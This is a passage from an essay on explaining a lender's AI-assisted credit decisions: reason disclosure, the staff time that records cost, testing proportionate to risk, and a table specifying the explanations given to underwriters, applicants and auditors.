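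The bank can tell a customer which payments looked suspicious, so that she can explain them, and disclose the exact threshold only to the auditor. But it must not replace a secret reason with a harmless one. If a fraud check decided the case, a letter that gives debt as the reason is false, and the applicant will waste time disputing the wrong thing.

The conflict over staff time is the easiest of these to estimate. If an underwriter takes ten seconds to write a reason, 400 applications a day take 67 minutes. Suppose two applicants a day complain, and answering each takes half an hour with a complete record and six hours without one. The record then saves 11 hours a day, far more than the time spent writing the notes. With one complaint a month, writing the notes would take more time than the record saved, although the lender might still need the record for an audit.

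The lender can also put less effort into decisions where the risk is lower. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes matching the effort of testing an AI tool to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the tool. A tool may not need formal approval if somebody fully and independently checks its output. Few underwriters check a score that thoroughly in 4.5 minutes, so the lender shouldn't use their review as a reason to test the model less. The lender could reasonably use shorter screens and simpler letters for a €500 overdraft than for a business loan, as long as it keeps the same core record for both.

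### A specification for the lender

Maxwell and Dumas start from a matrix of readers and purposes. Their example for a social media company that detects terrorist content, with a person acting on each alert, transfers to the lender almost unchanged:

| Reader | Purpose | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Controlling how the system performs | Global and local |
| Underwriter | Controlling how the system performs | Global and local |
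| Underwriter | Evaluating individual results | Local |
| Applicant | Understanding the system well enough to influence her own result | Global |
| Applicant | Contesting a decision | Global and local |
| Regulator, court or auditor | Controlling performance and dealing with challenges | Global and local |
| Regulator, court or auditor | Evaluating individual results | Local |

A fifth purpose in the CERRE report, openness in public administration, doesn't apply to a private lender. For each combination, Maxwell and Dumas would test explanations on the people who have to use them. Testing with four or five users is sometimes enough to judge an explanation reasonably well, but statistical accuracy may require dozens or hundreds.

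The matrix leaves out how the explanations relate to each other and treats the time available separately. The specification below covers both. Its word limits and test sizes are starting points for the lender to adjust after trying them.

| Requirement | Before the underwriter decides | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Does this recommendation fit the facts in the file? | Why did the lender refuse, and was that right under the rules at the time? |
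| Source | The decision record, created when the model scores the application | The same record; later analysis carries its own date |
| Timing | Ready before the file opens; the software blocks it if the data or model has changed | By the legal deadline, such as one month from a request under the GDPR |
| Length | 40 words at first, 100 on request | A one-page letter for the applicant; the full file for a reviewer, court or auditor |
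| Content | Score, limit, main factors and the recorded value of each | The same factors and values, plus all inputs, the lending rules, the underwriter's reasons and how to complain |
| Warnings | Above the score: missing data, unusual applicant or borderline result | Which warnings appeared, and what the underwriter did about them |
| Method | One attribution method and comparison group, fixed for each model version | The same ones; an auditor may add others |
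| Human reasons | The underwriter names the facts that decided the case | The letter reports those facts; the lender doesn't defend the refusal with new ones |
| Recording | An image of the screen, the sections she opened, and the times | The letter, any advice in it, and the result of any replay |
| Secrecy | The underwriter sees everything she needs for the review | The applicant gets the facts and true main reasons; the authority or court rules on protected details |
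| Correction | The underwriter can correct an input and run the model again | A reviewer can apply the original model and rules to corrected facts, and reverse the refusal |
| Testing | Timed reviews of past cases, some with known errors | Monthly replays of old decisions; at least five people outside the lender try to find a planted error using only the letter |
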